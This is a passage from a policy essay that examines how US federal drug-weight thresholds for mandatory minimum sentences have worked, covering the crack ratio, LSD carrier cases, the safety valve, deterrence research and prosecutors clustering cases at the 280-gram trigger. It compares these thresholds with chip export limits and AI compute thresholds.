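The most serious objection is that the limits encourage China to develop its own chips. The bureau conceded in 2023 that they might give Chinese suppliers an opening, but said it had aimed them at products China could not yet make. Lutnick cited the same worry when he argued for selling the H20. Strong demand for H20s before April 2025 suggests that Chinese companies still lacked a good enough alternative, which supports the defenders of strict limits. After the US government allowed sales again, Chinese officials discouraged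 companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. This weakens Lutnick's argument, because China's own policy did more than American licensing to keep the chip out during those months.

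## US drug penalties fixed by weight

The drug weights in US federal law are clear penalty triggers, because a dealer whose goods reach one faces at least five or ten years in prison. Exceeding a chip performance limit, by contrast, means that an exporter needs a licence. Congress set most of the drug weights in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986, which amended section 841 of Title 21 of the US Code, and no court or agency can change them.

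Selling any amount of these drugs is a crime, so the weights affect the sentence, not guilt. Congress used weight as a proxy for a dealer's importance. It wanted at least ten years for major traffickers, such as manufacturers and the heads of organisations, and at least five for people who managed the retail trade. A weight threshold is over-inclusive if a minor participant receives the sentence meant for a major trafficker, and under-inclusive if a major trafficker avoids it.

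The U.S. Code (2011) lists the drug weights that trigger a five-year minimum sentence, and the official text at GovInfo lists those that trigger a ten-year minimum. The table also shows the earlier weights for crack.

| Drug | Five-year minimum | Ten-year minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Powder cocaine | 500 g | 5 kg |
| Crack, 1986 to 2010 | 5 g | 50 g |
| Crack, since 2010 | 28 g | 280 g |
| LSD | 1 g | 10 g |
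| PCP, pure | 10 g | 100 g |
| PCP, mixture | 100 g | 1 kg |
| Methamphetamine, pure (since 1998) | 5 g | 50 g |
| Methamphetamine, mixture (since 1998) | 50 g | 500 g |
| Fentanyl | 40 g | 400 g |
| Fentanyl analogues | 10 g | 100 g |

Below the lower weight, a judge can generally impose any sentence up to 20 years. The range becomes 5 to 40 years at the lower weight and 10 years to life at the higher one. A judge could give two years to someone who sold 499 grams of powder cocaine, but would have to give at least five years for 500 grams.

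### Crack and powder cocaine

Crack is powder cocaine cooked with water and baking soda so that it can be smoked. The drug is the same, but smoking it has a faster and more intense effect. Under the 1986 Act, 5 grams of crack brought the same minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder, a disparity that became known as the 100-to-1 ratio. The parallel law on drug imports, which Justia reproduces in its older form, used the same two weights.

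Members of Congress believed that crack was far more addictive than powder and more closely tied to violence. But the ratio undermined their aim of punishing major traffickers most severely. The Sentencing Commission estimated that 5 grams of crack made 10 to 50 doses, while 500 grams of powder made 2,500 to 5,000. A supplier could sell 400 grams of powder without facing a mandatory minimum, while a customer who cooked 6 grams of it into about 5.4 grams of crack to sell would face at least five years.

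In 1988 Congress extended the five-year minimum sentence to people convicted of possessing crack, even if they had no plan to sell it. The minimum applied above 5 grams for a first conviction, above 3 grams for someone with one previous conviction for possessing crack, and above 1 gram for someone with two. For a first offence of possessing powder cocaine or heroin, the maximum was one year, whatever the amount.

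Supporters of the 1988 law reasoned that anyone with more than 5 grams of crack was probably a dealer. Possession with intent to sell was already a crime, but prosecutors had to prove the intent, and the new law let them prove a weight instead. At the low end of the Commission's estimate, 5 grams is ten doses, which a heavy user might well buy for himself.

### Weighing the paper

Unlike crack, LSD is not sold by weight, because a typical dose contains only 0.05 milligrams of the drug, too little to handle. Makers dissolve LSD in alcohol, apply the solution to a carrier such as blotting paper and let the alcohol evaporate. Dealers then cut the paper into squares, each holding one dose. Section 841 sets the five-year minimum at one gram of a "mixture or substance containing a detectable amount" of LSD, so courts had to decide whether to count the paper's weight.

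In *Chapman v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the weight of LSD used in sentencing includes the paper carrying it. Richard Chapman and two other men had sold 1,000 doses on ten sheets of blotting paper. The LSD alone weighed about 50 milligrams, a twentieth of the one-gram trigger, but with the paper it weighed 5.7 grams. The trial court used the larger figure and sentenced the men to 96, 63 and 60 months.

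Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, noted that Congress had set one weight for pure PCP or methamphetamine and a higher one for a mixture. He reasoned that Congress therefore knew how to count only the pure drug, and had not done so for LSD. He also argued that LSD on paper fit the dictionary definition of a mixture, which can consist of two things that mingle but remain separate. LSD crystals lodge among the paper's fibres, and users often swallow both together. The weight of a glass bottle or a car carrying LSD would not count, he wrote, because the drug does not mix with either and is easily separated from them.

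The history of drug penalties also supported Rehnquist. A 1970 Act based penalties on whether a drug was a narcotic, regardless of quantity. In 1984 Congress switched to the weight of the pure drug. Retail dealers then received lighter sentences than Congress wanted, because they sell heavily diluted drugs. In 1986 Congress therefore adopted what a House report called a "market-oriented" approach, in which courts would weigh drugs in the form in which they are sold. Rehnquist cited heroin cases in which the mixture was as little as 1.2 per cent heroin, and Congress plainly meant courts to weigh the whole mixture.

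The three men also argued that the rule was arbitrary and therefore unconstitutional. Rehnquist replied that blotting paper makes LSD easier to carry, hide and sell, so Congress could reasonably count its weight when setting penalties. He added that weighing the paper avoids disputes about how much pure drug it contains. In any case, he wrote, Congress could lawfully impose the same fixed sentence for selling any quantity of LSD.

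The defendants gave the Court figures for 100 doses on different carriers. The sentences are the Sentencing Guidelines ranges, which judges then had to follow and which used the same weighing method. The last column is the one-gram trigger divided by the weight of a single dose.

| Carrier | Weight of 100 doses | Guidelines range for 100 doses | Doses needed for the five-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
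| None (pure LSD) | 5 mg | 10–16 months | 20,000 |
| Gelatin capsule | 225 mg | 27–33 months | 445 |
| Blotting paper | 1.4 g | 63–78 months | 72 |
| Sugar cube | 227 g | 188–235 months | 1 |

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought these results too bizarre for Congress to have intended. He wrote that nobody would call a used blotter a mixture of ink and paper, so the wording was at least ambiguous. He pointed out that the chairman of the Sentencing Commission had told Congress in 1989 that the statute was unclear about carriers. The Senate then approved an amendment by Senator Joe Biden to exclude carriers from the calculation, but the bill containing it never passed the House. The majority considered failed bills a poor guide to what an earlier Congress had meant.

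Stevens drew heavily on Richard Posner, an appeals judge who had dissented when his court heard the case. Posner wrote that Congress might as well have told courts to "weigh the carrier and forget the LSD". He observed that a manufacturer with 19,999 pure doses would escape the five-year minimum, while someone who sold five doses on sugar cubes would get at least ten years. Blotting paper also varied in weight, and another defendant had sold 472 doses on paper weighing 7.3 grams, more than Chapman's paper, though Chapman had sold over twice as many doses.

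He also compared sentences for LSD with those for other drugs. Stanley Marshall, an LSD dealer whose case the lower court had decided together with Chapman's, had received 20 years for selling nearly 12,000 doses. A heroin dealer would have had to sell 10 kilograms, enough for one to two million doses, to receive a comparable sentence.

The majority's reading of the wording was more convincing, since the separate weights for pure PCP are hard to explain on the other reading. But its account of the law's purpose fits LSD badly. Diluted heroin is sold by weight, so the weight gives some indication of the size of the business, whereas LSD is sold by the dose and heavier paper adds no value to the sale. Rehnquist noted that dealers choose their carriers and could pick ones that reduce their sentences. But a dealer who switched from the blotting paper in the table to gelatin could sell six times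 as many doses before reaching the five-year minimum, which is the opposite of what Congress wanted.

### Couriers and the safety valve

Weight can also mislead when it includes only the drug. A courier may carry several kilograms for the owner without knowing the buyer or sharing the profit. The large amount reflects the owner's importance, but it also determines the courier's minimum sentence.

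In 1994 Congress created an exception known as the safety valve. It lets a judge ignore the minimum if the defendant meets five conditions:

- The defendant has little or no criminal record.
- He did not use violence or have a gun in connection with the offence.
- Nobody died or suffered serious injury.
- He did not organise or lead others.
- He has truthfully told the government everything he knows about the offence.

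The last condition helps couriers because the information they give need not be useful. Under an older exception, prosecutors can ask for a sentence below the minimum if a defendant gives substantial help against other people. That is easier for an organiser, who can name suppliers and partners, than for a courier, who may know only one other person involved.

At first the safety valve excluded almost anyone with more than a trivial criminal record. Congress relaxed this condition in 2018, but a single previous sentence of more than 13 months still usually disqualifies a defendant. The Supreme Court confirmed this strict reading in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024).

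The Guidelines allow for minor roles by lowering the offence level, which starts from the drug's weight and rises or falls with the facts of the case. The level and the defendant's criminal record determine a recommended range in months. Judges had to follow these ranges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) reproduces a provision that took effect in November 2025. The provision generally reduces the level by four for couriers and lookouts, whose roles it treats as plainly among the lowest in drug trafficking. Courts no longer have to find that a courier was less to blame than the average participant. A defendant who meets the safety valve's conditions gets a further reduction of two levels.

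Suppose a courier drives 6 kilograms of powder cocaine across the country for $1,500. The weight is above the 5-kilogram threshold for a ten-year mandatory minimum sentence. He and the organiser who owns the cocaine both plead guilty, which lowers each offence level by three. The organiser's level also rises by four for leading a large group.

| Defendant | Guidelines range | Statutory minimum |
|---|---|---|
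| Courier with one minor conviction | 37–46 months | None, because the safety valve applies |
| Courier who once served 14 months for stealing a car | 51–63 months | 120 months |
| Organiser with one minor conviction | 108–135 months | 120 months |

The car theft adds little to the courier's Guidelines range, but it disqualifies him from the safety valve and at least doubles the shortest sentence he can expect. He must serve the same minimum as the man who hired him. The safety valve therefore corrects the error for some couriers but not for others who played the same part in the crime.

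Prosecutors can also avoid a minimum by leaving the weight out of the charge, but whether they do depends on who runs the Justice Department. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told them to leave it out for certain low-level, non-violent defendants, and in 2017 Jeff Sessions withdrew the instruction.

### The Commission's new way of weighing LSD

Congress never removed the paper's weight from the LSD calculation, but the Sentencing Commission largely did so for the Guidelines in November 1993. It told courts to stop weighing carriers and to assume that each dose on a carrier weighed 0.4 milligrams, of which 0.05 represented the drug and 0.35 the paper. A dealer's sentence under the Guidelines would then depend on the number of doses, not the weight of the paper. The Commission explained that carriers varied widely in weight and that the old method gave LSD dealers sentences out of proportion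 to those for more dangerous drugs such as PCP. It applied the change to people already in prison.

Meirl Neal was one of them. Police arrested him in 1988 for selling 11,456 doses of LSD on paper. The drug and paper together weighed 109.51 grams, so he faced a minimum of ten years, and his Guidelines range was 188 to 235 months. He was sentenced to 192 months. The new method counted each dose as 0.4 milligrams, which reduced the total to 4.58 grams and his range to 70 to 87 months. He argued that the statute should now use the same method, which would put him below the ten grams that triggered the ten-year minimum.

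In *Neal v. United States* (1996, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It had already interpreted the statute in *Chapman*, and the Commission had no power to amend the statute. The Commission had acknowledged that its method did not override the statutory minimum. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that if the statute was unwise or unfair, Congress had to change it. Because Neal could not receive less than 120 months, the new method could cut his sentence by at most 72 months, while the Guidelines alone would have supported a cut of 105 to 122 months.

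Courts still have to calculate the weight of LSD twice, once under the statute and once under the Guidelines. The difference often matters more for smaller dealers. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Theodore Muller* (1995), the defendant's 975 doses weighed 6.62 grams with the paper. The revised Guidelines recommended 27 to 33 months, but the statute required 60. At 0.4 milligrams each, his doses would have weighed 0.39 grams, well below the threshold for the five-year sentence.

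A previous drug conviction could increase the minimum sentence further. The U.S. Department of Justice described a case in which a district court imposed a 20-year minimum on a man with a previous drug felony. His 14,200 doses weighed 101 grams with the paper, but would have counted as 5.68 grams under the Commission's method. An appeals court sent the case back for resentencing. In 2018 Congress cut the minimum for such repeat offenders to 15 years and limited it to those with more serious records.

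### How the 100-to-1 ratio lasted until 2010

Congress let the Commission's change to the Guidelines on LSD stand, but not its change on crack. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice* (2026) explains that the Commission must normally send amendments to Congress by 1 May, and that they take effect on 1 November unless Congress passes a law to stop them. In 1995 the Commission voted four to three to treat crack and powder cocaine equally by weight in the Guidelines and to add time separately for violence and other aggravating conduct. It also asked Congress to change the statutory ratio and repeal the minimum for possession.

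Congress rejected the amendment, and President Bill Clinton signed the rejection into law on 30 October, two days before the change would have taken effect. It was the first time Congress had blocked a Guidelines amendment. Lawmakers told the Commission that crack sentences should generally remain higher than those for the same amount of powder.

Even if Congress had allowed the amendment, a dealer with 5 grams of crack would still have faced a five-year minimum sentence under the statute. The amendment would have helped people caught with less than that and people whose Guidelines range was well above their statutory minimum.

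The Commission again recommended a lower ratio in 1997, 2002 and 2007. Its reports found that the penalties fell mainly on low-level dealers and on Black defendants, who made up more than four-fifths of those sentenced for crack in 2006. In 2007 it lowered the Guidelines penalties for crack by two levels, and this time Congress did not object.

The statute did not change until August 2010, when the Fair Sentencing Act raised the five-year trigger for crack from 5 to 28 grams and the ten-year trigger from 50 to 280. This left a ratio of about 18 to 1 between powder and crack cocaine. Someone who sold 20 grams of crack no longer faced a mandatory minimum. The Act also abolished the five-year minimum for possessing crack. But it did not shorten the sentences of people already serving time for the same conduct, and Congress did not let them apply for shorter sentences until 2018. A bill to remove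 the remaining difference passed the House in 2021 by 361 votes to 66, but the Senate did not pass it.

### Amendment 782

The Commission made its broadest change to drug quantities in 2014. It had originally set the Guidelines so that a first offender with exactly the trigger weight would get a range starting just above the mandatory minimum. For 500 grams of powder cocaine, that range was 63 to 78 months. Amendment 782 lowered the offense level for most drug quantities by two, bringing the range to 51 to 63 months.

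The statutory triggers limited the amendment's effect. A first offender's range for 450 grams of powder fell from 51–63 months to 41–51. For 550 grams it fell from 63–78 to 51–63, but the judge still could not go below 60 unless the safety valve or another exception applied. Without an exception, the bottom of the range therefore fell by 3 months in practice instead of 12.

Nevertheless, the Commission made the amendment retroactive without a vote in Congress, and courts shortened the sentences of more than 30,000 prisoners by about two years on average. Many of these prisoners were serving terms far above their minimums, where the Guidelines had more influence than the statute.

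### Methamphetamine and the decline of purity as a signal

Methamphetamine penalties depend on purity as well as weight. A dealer reaches the five-year minimum with 5 grams of the pure drug or 50 grams of a mixture. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025) explains that when Congress first drew this distinction in 1988, the drug was rarely more than 50 per cent pure. Courts saw someone with a very pure supply as closer to the source and therefore more important.

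It is no longer reasonable to infer a person's rank in the trade from the purity of their methamphetamine. Methamphetamine less than 90 per cent pure is now rare at any level. The Commission found an average purity of 95.2 per cent among high-level suppliers and 93.3 per cent among employees of drug organisations. The penalties for pure methamphetamine were meant for people near the top of the trade, but couriers made up 31.3 per cent of those sentenced for it, compared with 13.5 per cent of those sentenced for a mixture.

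A laboratory test can therefore double the minimum. If a dealer has 54 grams at 93 per cent purity, the pure drug weighs about 50.2 grams, which triggers the ten-year minimum. Without a test, prosecutors might be able to prove only 54 grams of a mixture, which brings the five-year minimum. *Feds Seek Public Comment on Meth Sentencing, Untouched for Decades*, an article in the drug policy magazine *Filter*, reports that the frequency of testing varies widely across the country. It adds that methamphetamine now accounts for almost half of federal trafficking cases and brings an average sentence of eight years, over a year and a half longer than for fentanyl.

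In 1998 Congress lowered the triggers for pure methamphetamine to 5 and 50 grams to match those for crack. In 2010 it raised the crack triggers but left the methamphetamine triggers unchanged.

The Commission has twice proposed removing or reducing the purity distinction in the Guidelines, most recently in December 2025. Most commenters who wanted a change agreed that purity was no longer a good measure of blame. Some wanted every case to use the present weights for mixtures, which would shorten many sentences, while others wanted the present weights for the pure drug, which would lengthen some. Any amendment needs four commissioners' votes, and only five commissioners were in office in April 2026. The transcript of that month's meeting, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026), records no vote on methamphetamine. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of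 Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) does not mention drug quantities, though it lists a general review of the Guidelines as they approach their fortieth anniversary.

Even if the Commission adopted its proposal, the ten-to-one ratio between mixtures and the pure drug would remain in the statute.

### Fentanyl-related substances

The Commission did adopt one change to drug quantities in April 2026, because Congress had passed a new law. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 permanently bans "fentanyl-related substances", which it defines by their chemical structure. It gives them the same triggers as fentanyl analogues, 10 grams for five years and 100 grams for ten. The triggers for fentanyl are four times as high. The Commission's amendment took effect on 1 November 2026.

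A substance can resemble fentanyl in structure without having the same effect, so the definition may cover weak or even protective compounds. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, explains that the Commission allowed for this in the Guidelines by letting a defendant avoid the usual offence level if they show that the substance counteracts fentanyl or is significantly less potent. The court then uses the weights for the most closely related drug. Resch objects that most federal drug defendants are poor and may struggle to obtain expert evidence.

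He also accuses the Commission of importing harsh penalties into the Guidelines without examining them. The amendment may change fewer sentences than his criticism suggests. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Drug Offenses* (2026) reports that courts were already treating most such cases as if they involved fentanyl analogues.

The Commission's exception applies only to the Guidelines. If a defendant in a case involving 10 grams of a fentanyl-related substance proves that the substance is much weaker than fentanyl, the recommended range may fall, but under the reasoning in *Neal* the Commission cannot lower the five-year minimum.

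## Whether weight-based drug penalties deterred

Congress hoped that long fixed sentences would discourage people from dealing large quantities of drugs. It is hard to tell whether they did. The National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) notes that there are no national figures for the overall level of drug crime, so researchers have looked at cocaine prices, surveys of drug use and rates of reoffending instead. Most studied imprisonment in general, so their results are only indirect evidence about the weight thresholds.

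### Cocaine prices and drug use

Economists expect the threat of prison to work partly through prices. A dealer who risks more years in prison charges more to compensate, and some customers buy less. *Are Mandatory Minimum Drug Sentences Cost-Effective?* (Caulkins, 1997) summarised a study in which Caulkins and three colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, modelled this process. They assumed that a dealer wants an extra $85,000 for risking another year in prison. They estimated how much cocaine consumption would fall over 15 years for each additional million dollars the government spent.

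| Use of the extra $1 million | Cocaine consumption avoided |
|---|---|
| Longer sentences for typical dealers | Almost 13 kg |
| More arrests, prosecutions and prison terms of ordinary length for typical dealers | Just over 27 kg |
| Treatment for heavy users | Just over 100 kg |

Longer sentences did worst because prison is expensive. Arresting more dealers also lets the government seize more drugs and property, and those losses cost dealers more per public dollar than extra prison time does. The ranking depends on how far ahead the government looks, because prices rise as soon as the threat of punishment does, while the government pays for long sentences years later. Longer sentences beat extra arrests only if the government ignored everything after about three years.

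These figures come from a model, not from observing dealers. For typical dealers, the team modeled longer sentences for everyone convicted, because there was little data on drug weights outside the federal courts. Among federal dealers with enough cocaine to trigger a minimum sentence, long sentences did better but still ranked below both alternatives. Long sentences ranked first only for dealers who cost more than $30,000 to arrest and valued a year of freedom at over $250,000. Caulkins argued that weight is a poor way to identify such dealers because they often pay others to carry the drugs.

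In *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*, Kuziemko and Levitt (2004) compared real cocaine prices across US states from 1983 to 1996, using data from undercover purchases by federal agents. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They measured the certainty of punishment by drug arrests per resident, and its severity by the share of those arrests that led to prison. An increase of 280 arrests per 100,000 residents went with cocaine prices 12 to 22 per cent higher. An increase of eight percentage points in the share of arrests leading to prison went with estimated prices between 2 per cent lower and 9 per cent higher, but none of these estimates was statistically significant.

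They estimated that tougher punishment between 1985 and 1996 had made cocaine 5 to 15 per cent more expensive than it would otherwise have been. Cocaine prices fell sharply during the 1980s, so on this estimate they would have fallen further without the extra arrests and imprisonment. If customers cut their purchases in proportion to the price increase, consumption was also 5 to 15 per cent lower. This is evidence that enforcement reduced drug use, but most of the effect came from arrests. Even the estimated effect of arrests may be too high, because growing demand for cocaine would raise both prices and arrests.

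The study is weaker evidence about mandatory minimums, because the federal weight thresholds mostly affect how long people stay in prison. State prisons held more drug offenders because courts sent more people there, not because they stayed longer.

Pew Charitable Trusts (2018), a US research and advocacy organisation, found no statistically significant relationship in 2014 data between a state's rate of imprisonment for drug offences and its levels of drug use, overdose deaths or drug arrests. Adjusting for income, unemployment, education and race did not change this result. Tennessee, for example, imprisoned drug offenders at more than three times New Jersey's rate, but almost the same share of people in each state reported using drugs.

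A comparison of 50 states in a single year could easily miss a modest effect, and could miss a larger one if states with worse drug problems imprisoned more people in response. Pew drew no conclusions about cause. National trends are no better as evidence. A later brief from Pew Charitable Trusts reports that drug use and overdose deaths rose between 2009 and 2019 while the number of people in prison for drugs fell. That pattern is consistent with deterrence, but the spread of fentanyl explains much of the rise in deaths.

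### Certainty and severity

Research on other crimes has also found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The criminologist Nagin reached this conclusion in a 2013 review and restates it in *Deterrence*. He considers five studies especially convincing, none of them about drug dealing.

| Threat | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A short stay in jail for not paying a fine | A randomised trial | Many more people paid |
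| At least 25 years in prison for a third serious felony in California | People with two such convictions, and people tried for two but convicted of one | Arrests about 20 per cent lower in the first group |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | Adults and juveniles in Richmond, and Richmond and similar cities | No apparent effect |
| Adult courts from the age of 18 in Florida | The same people before and after that birthday | A very small fall in offending, not statistically significant |
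| Adult courts, in a national survey of young men | Before and after they reached the age limit | They thought jail more likely, but did not clearly offend less |

The trial with unpaid fines suggests that a mild punishment can deter people if it is nearly certain. The National Research Council describes a similar experiment in Hawaii, where people on probation spent a day or two in jail whenever they failed a drug test. They failed far fewer tests than a comparison group did.

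Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter people, but that lengthening an already long one adds little. Federal drug minimums start at five years, so on his account the step from five years to ten should have a small effect.

The California study provides the strongest evidence of the five that penalties deter, since it found a substantial 20 per cent fall in arrests. But the threatened penalty was extreme, and it applied to people who had already been convicted twice and so had good reason to know about it. The study's economists calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented.

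Another California law, passed in 1982, lengthened sentences for people who repeated certain serious crimes. Kessler and Levitt estimated that it reduced those crimes by 4 per cent in its first year. Few offenders would have been released that soon under the old sentences, so the fall looked like deterrence rather than the result of keeping more offenders in prison. Webster and colleagues objected that these crimes had begun to fall before the law passed. Levitt replied that they then fell further than other crimes in California, a difference that did not appear in the rest of the country. The National Research Council reviewed this dispute and the other evidence, and judged the deterrent effect of lengthening already long sentences to be "modest at best".

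Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. The grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving published a review whose author re-ran the calculations in several studies, including one on state laws that raised minimum sentences, and found that most showed little deterrence. Durlauf and Nagin think mandatory minimums are hard to justify as a deterrent, though they call their conclusions tentative. Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, its speed second and its severity last.

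### Why a longer sentence may not deter a seller

Most crimes do not lead to an arrest. According to the National Research Council, victims report only about half of all crimes, and police make roughly one arrest for every four robberies reported. If victims report robberies at the average rate, about one robbery in eight leads to an arrest. A drug sale has no victim with a reason to call the police, so any one sale is probably much less likely to lead to an arrest.

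Suppose a seller has a 10 per cent chance each year of going to prison for three years. Raising the sentence to five years would increase his expected punishment as much as raising the chance of prison to about 17 per cent, but the two changes may not feel the same to him. He may hardly think about the fourth and fifth years, while he can lose his job and his family's respect as soon as he is arrested, however long the sentence is.

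Offenders may also not know what sentence they face. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, cites this ignorance as one reason harsher penalties fail to deter. Drug penalties are harder to learn than most because the weights that trigger them differ from drug to drug.

A dealer who knows the weight thresholds has less reason to limit his quantities once he has passed the highest one. The mandatory minimum is ten years for both 5 and 50 kilograms of powder cocaine, so the statute provides no marginal deterrence between those amounts. Only the advisory ranges in the Sentencing Guidelines keep rising with weight.

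When the threat deters one seller, another may take his place. Pew Charitable Trusts quotes the National Research Council's finding that mandatory minimums "have few, if any, deterrent effects", which is based partly on decades of evidence that street dealers are quickly replaced after an arrest. Pew also cites Sentencing Commission figures showing that only 11 per cent of federal drug offenders in 2009 were importers or high-level suppliers. Nearly half were street dealers, couriers or others in minor roles, who are probably the easiest to replace. Kuziemko and Levitt point out that a penalty can still raise prices even if sellers are replaced, because the new seller runs the same risk and will want to be paid for it.

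### Incapacitation, reoffending and cooperation

Long sentences could reduce crime without deterring anyone, because people in prison cannot commit crimes outside it, an effect criminologists call incapacitation. Imprisoning drug sellers does little to reduce drug sales if others replace them, but it could reduce theft and violence, because many drug offenders also commit those crimes. Kuziemko and Levitt could not distinguish the effect of imprisoning drug offenders on violent and property crime from the effect of imprisoning other offenders.

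The number of drug prisoners in the US grew by about 375,000 between 1980 and 2000. Prisons were so full that, for every two drug offenders who entered, roughly one other prisoner left early. After allowing for these early releases, two economists estimated that the growth in drug imprisonment had reduced violent and property crime by 1 to 3 per cent. A 3 per cent reduction would mean about 500 fewer homicides and 60,000 fewer burglaries a year.

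They still doubted that the policy was worth its cost of $12 billion a year. Lower cocaine use alone would justify that sum only if each gram did about $270 of harm to people other than the user. They cited an estimate for all illegal drugs that implied a total cost of only about $50 per gram of cocaine, including harm to users. A summary of their earlier draft (Kuziemko and Levitt 2001), in *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders*, was more favourable, reporting that the spending almost paid for itself.

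The Sentencing Commission applied its cuts in Guidelines penalties to people already in prison, which let researchers test whether the last part of a long sentence makes people less likely to reoffend. After the 2007 change to crack penalties, courts shortened 16,511 sentences by an average of 26 months, according to the advocacy group FWD.us (2024). The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2014) compared people released early with similar people who had served their full terms before the change. Prison Legal News' *Prisoners Getting Retroactive Relief Have Lower Recidivism Rate* reports that 43.3 per cent of those released early reoffended within five years, compared with 47.8 per cent of those who served full terms. The difference was not statistically significant. Three members of the Commission's staff, Hunt, Maass and Kostyshak (2018), also found no difference in reoffending among people whose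 sentences fell after the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010.

The largest comparison, made after Amendment 782, covered 7,121 people who left prison an average of 37 months early and 7,132 who served their full terms, according to the Presley Center (2020), a research centre at the University of California, Riverside. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that 27.9 per cent of the first group and 30.5 per cent of the second reoffended, and reported no statistically significant difference. By a simple calculation, a gap that size in groups this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lower rate was among the people released early. In either case, there is no sign that longer sentences reduced reoffending.

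However, these studies compare what people did after leaving prison, so they do not measure incapacitation. Nearly 2,000 of the people released early under Amendment 782 reoffended, many of them presumably during months they would otherwise have spent in prison. Judges could refuse a reduction to prisoners they considered dangerous, which may have made the early-release group look better. The comparisons also cannot show whether the threat of a long sentence had kept other people from dealing.

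Defenders of mandatory minimums also value them as a way to get information. A defendant who faces ten years may be able to get less only by cooperating, and what he tells investigators may lead them to his supplier. In that case a severe penalty makes arrests more likely, and Kuziemko and Levitt's method would attribute the benefit to the arrests rather than to the penalty. None of these studies measured how many arrests result from such cooperation. Minimums also help prosecutors obtain guilty pleas, so prosecutors have their own reasons to care whether a case reaches the trigger weight.

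### The cluster of cases at 280 grams

In 2010, the weight of crack that triggers a ten-year minimum sentence rose from 50 grams to 280, which gave researchers an unusually good test. Dealers often trade in round amounts, so a cluster of cases at 50 or 500 grams proves little, but they have no obvious commercial reason to deal in 280 grams.

Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, examined about 50,000 federal crack cases sentenced between 1999 and 2015. The share involving 280 to 290 grams rose from about 0.5 per cent before the 2010 change to 3.8 per cent afterwards. It rose by 3.44 percentage points among Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.35 points among white defendants. Because there were only 544 white defendants after 2010, Tuttle checked whether the difference could be due to chance. Tuttle ran 500 simulations in which white defendants were assigned to the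 range at the rate for Black and Hispanic defendants, and only six produced a gap as large as the real one.

Sellers do not seem to have caused the cluster at or just above 280 grams. If they had known about the new trigger and tried to avoid it, they would have kept below that weight. Some who had kept below the old trigger of 50 grams might also have begun to carry more. But after 2010, Black and Hispanic people did not report more selling in surveys, and police did not seize larger amounts from them. This is the most direct evidence on whether the weights influenced sellers, though some may have lacked the money or customers to deal in larger amounts.

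Tuttle found no cluster at 280 grams in the seizure records either, which makes it unlikely that the police were responsible. The cluster first appears in the case files of federal prosecutors, where the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams rose by 7.8 percentage points. Many of those files do not record a weight, and the rise is about 2.4 points if none of the cases with missing weights belongs in that range.

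Prosecutors can influence the weight because the law counts all the drugs a defendant was responsible for selling, not just those the police found. Suppose police find 100 grams of crack in a seller's flat, and an informant says he bought 15 grams a week from the seller for 12 weeks. The total is 280 grams, which carries a minimum sentence of ten years. If the informant had remembered 14 grams a week, the total would be 268 grams and the minimum five years. In a conspiracy case, the court can also count drugs sold by other members of the group, so a seller may be unable to work out which penalty he faces.

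Tuttle found that the extra cases at the trigger came mainly from below it. Cases between 50 and 280 grams became less common, by enough to account for about 80 per cent of the increase, while cases above 290 grams did not decline. This is evidence against the leniency explanation some researchers had suggested, in which prosecutors and defendants negotiate larger amounts down to the trigger. The cluster was also larger among cases that went to trial, so plea bargains cannot fully explain it.

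Only about 20 to 30 per cent of prosecutors were responsible. Those who had many cases just above the old 50-gram trigger also tended to have many just above the new ones, and this continued when they moved to another district. After one of them arrived, other prosecutors in the district began to have more cases just above the trigger. Individual prosecutors handle few crack cases, so the percentage is approximate, but three different methods gave similar results.

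In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that at trial a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact that triggers a mandatory minimum, such as a drug weight. Previously a judge had only needed to think it more likely than not. In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1 per cent in 2011–2013 to 6.8 per cent in 2014–2016. Attorney General Eric Holder's instruction to leave weights out of some charges came two months after the ruling and might explain part of the fall. But more than two-thirds of the defendants in the cluster had criminal records too serious for his policy to cover. Tuttle concludes that some prosecutors had been relying on evidence that would not have convinced a jury. They may have looked harder for evidence once it could add years to a sentence, so this does not mean that they invented the weights.

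The people who responded to the trigger were therefore those who knew exactly where it was and could influence the number the court used. Nvidia was in the same position when it designed chips around the export limits. A street seller may not know the trigger and has little control over what an informant says about him.

The racial gap is harder to explain. Before 2010, drug weights in cases between 60 and 280 grams were distributed almost identically for white defendants and for Black and Hispanic defendants, so the gap probably does not arise because Black and Hispanic defendants dealt in larger amounts. It also appears among defendants with similar education, age or criminal records. Clusters of Black and Hispanic cases were larger in states where people searched Google more often for a racial slur, which Tuttle takes as suggestive evidence of prejudice. However, the searches were made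 by a state's residents in general and may not reflect its prosecutors' views, and prosecutors know things about a case that are missing from the data.

After 2010, defendants just below the new 280-gram threshold, with 270 to 280 grams, received an average of 9.6 years, while those just above it, with 280 to 290 grams, received 11.4. The Fair Sentencing Act shortened crack sentences by about 1.3 years on average, but it would have shortened them further if prosecutors had not moved some cases above the threshold.

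## Fixed and revisable thresholds compared

The drug weights and the AI thresholds differ in what happens to someone who crosses them and in who can change them.

| | Only a legislature can change it | An agency or commission can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | California's 10^26 operations (SB 53) | The EU's 10^25 FLOP, and the 10^26 operations in the 2023 federal order |
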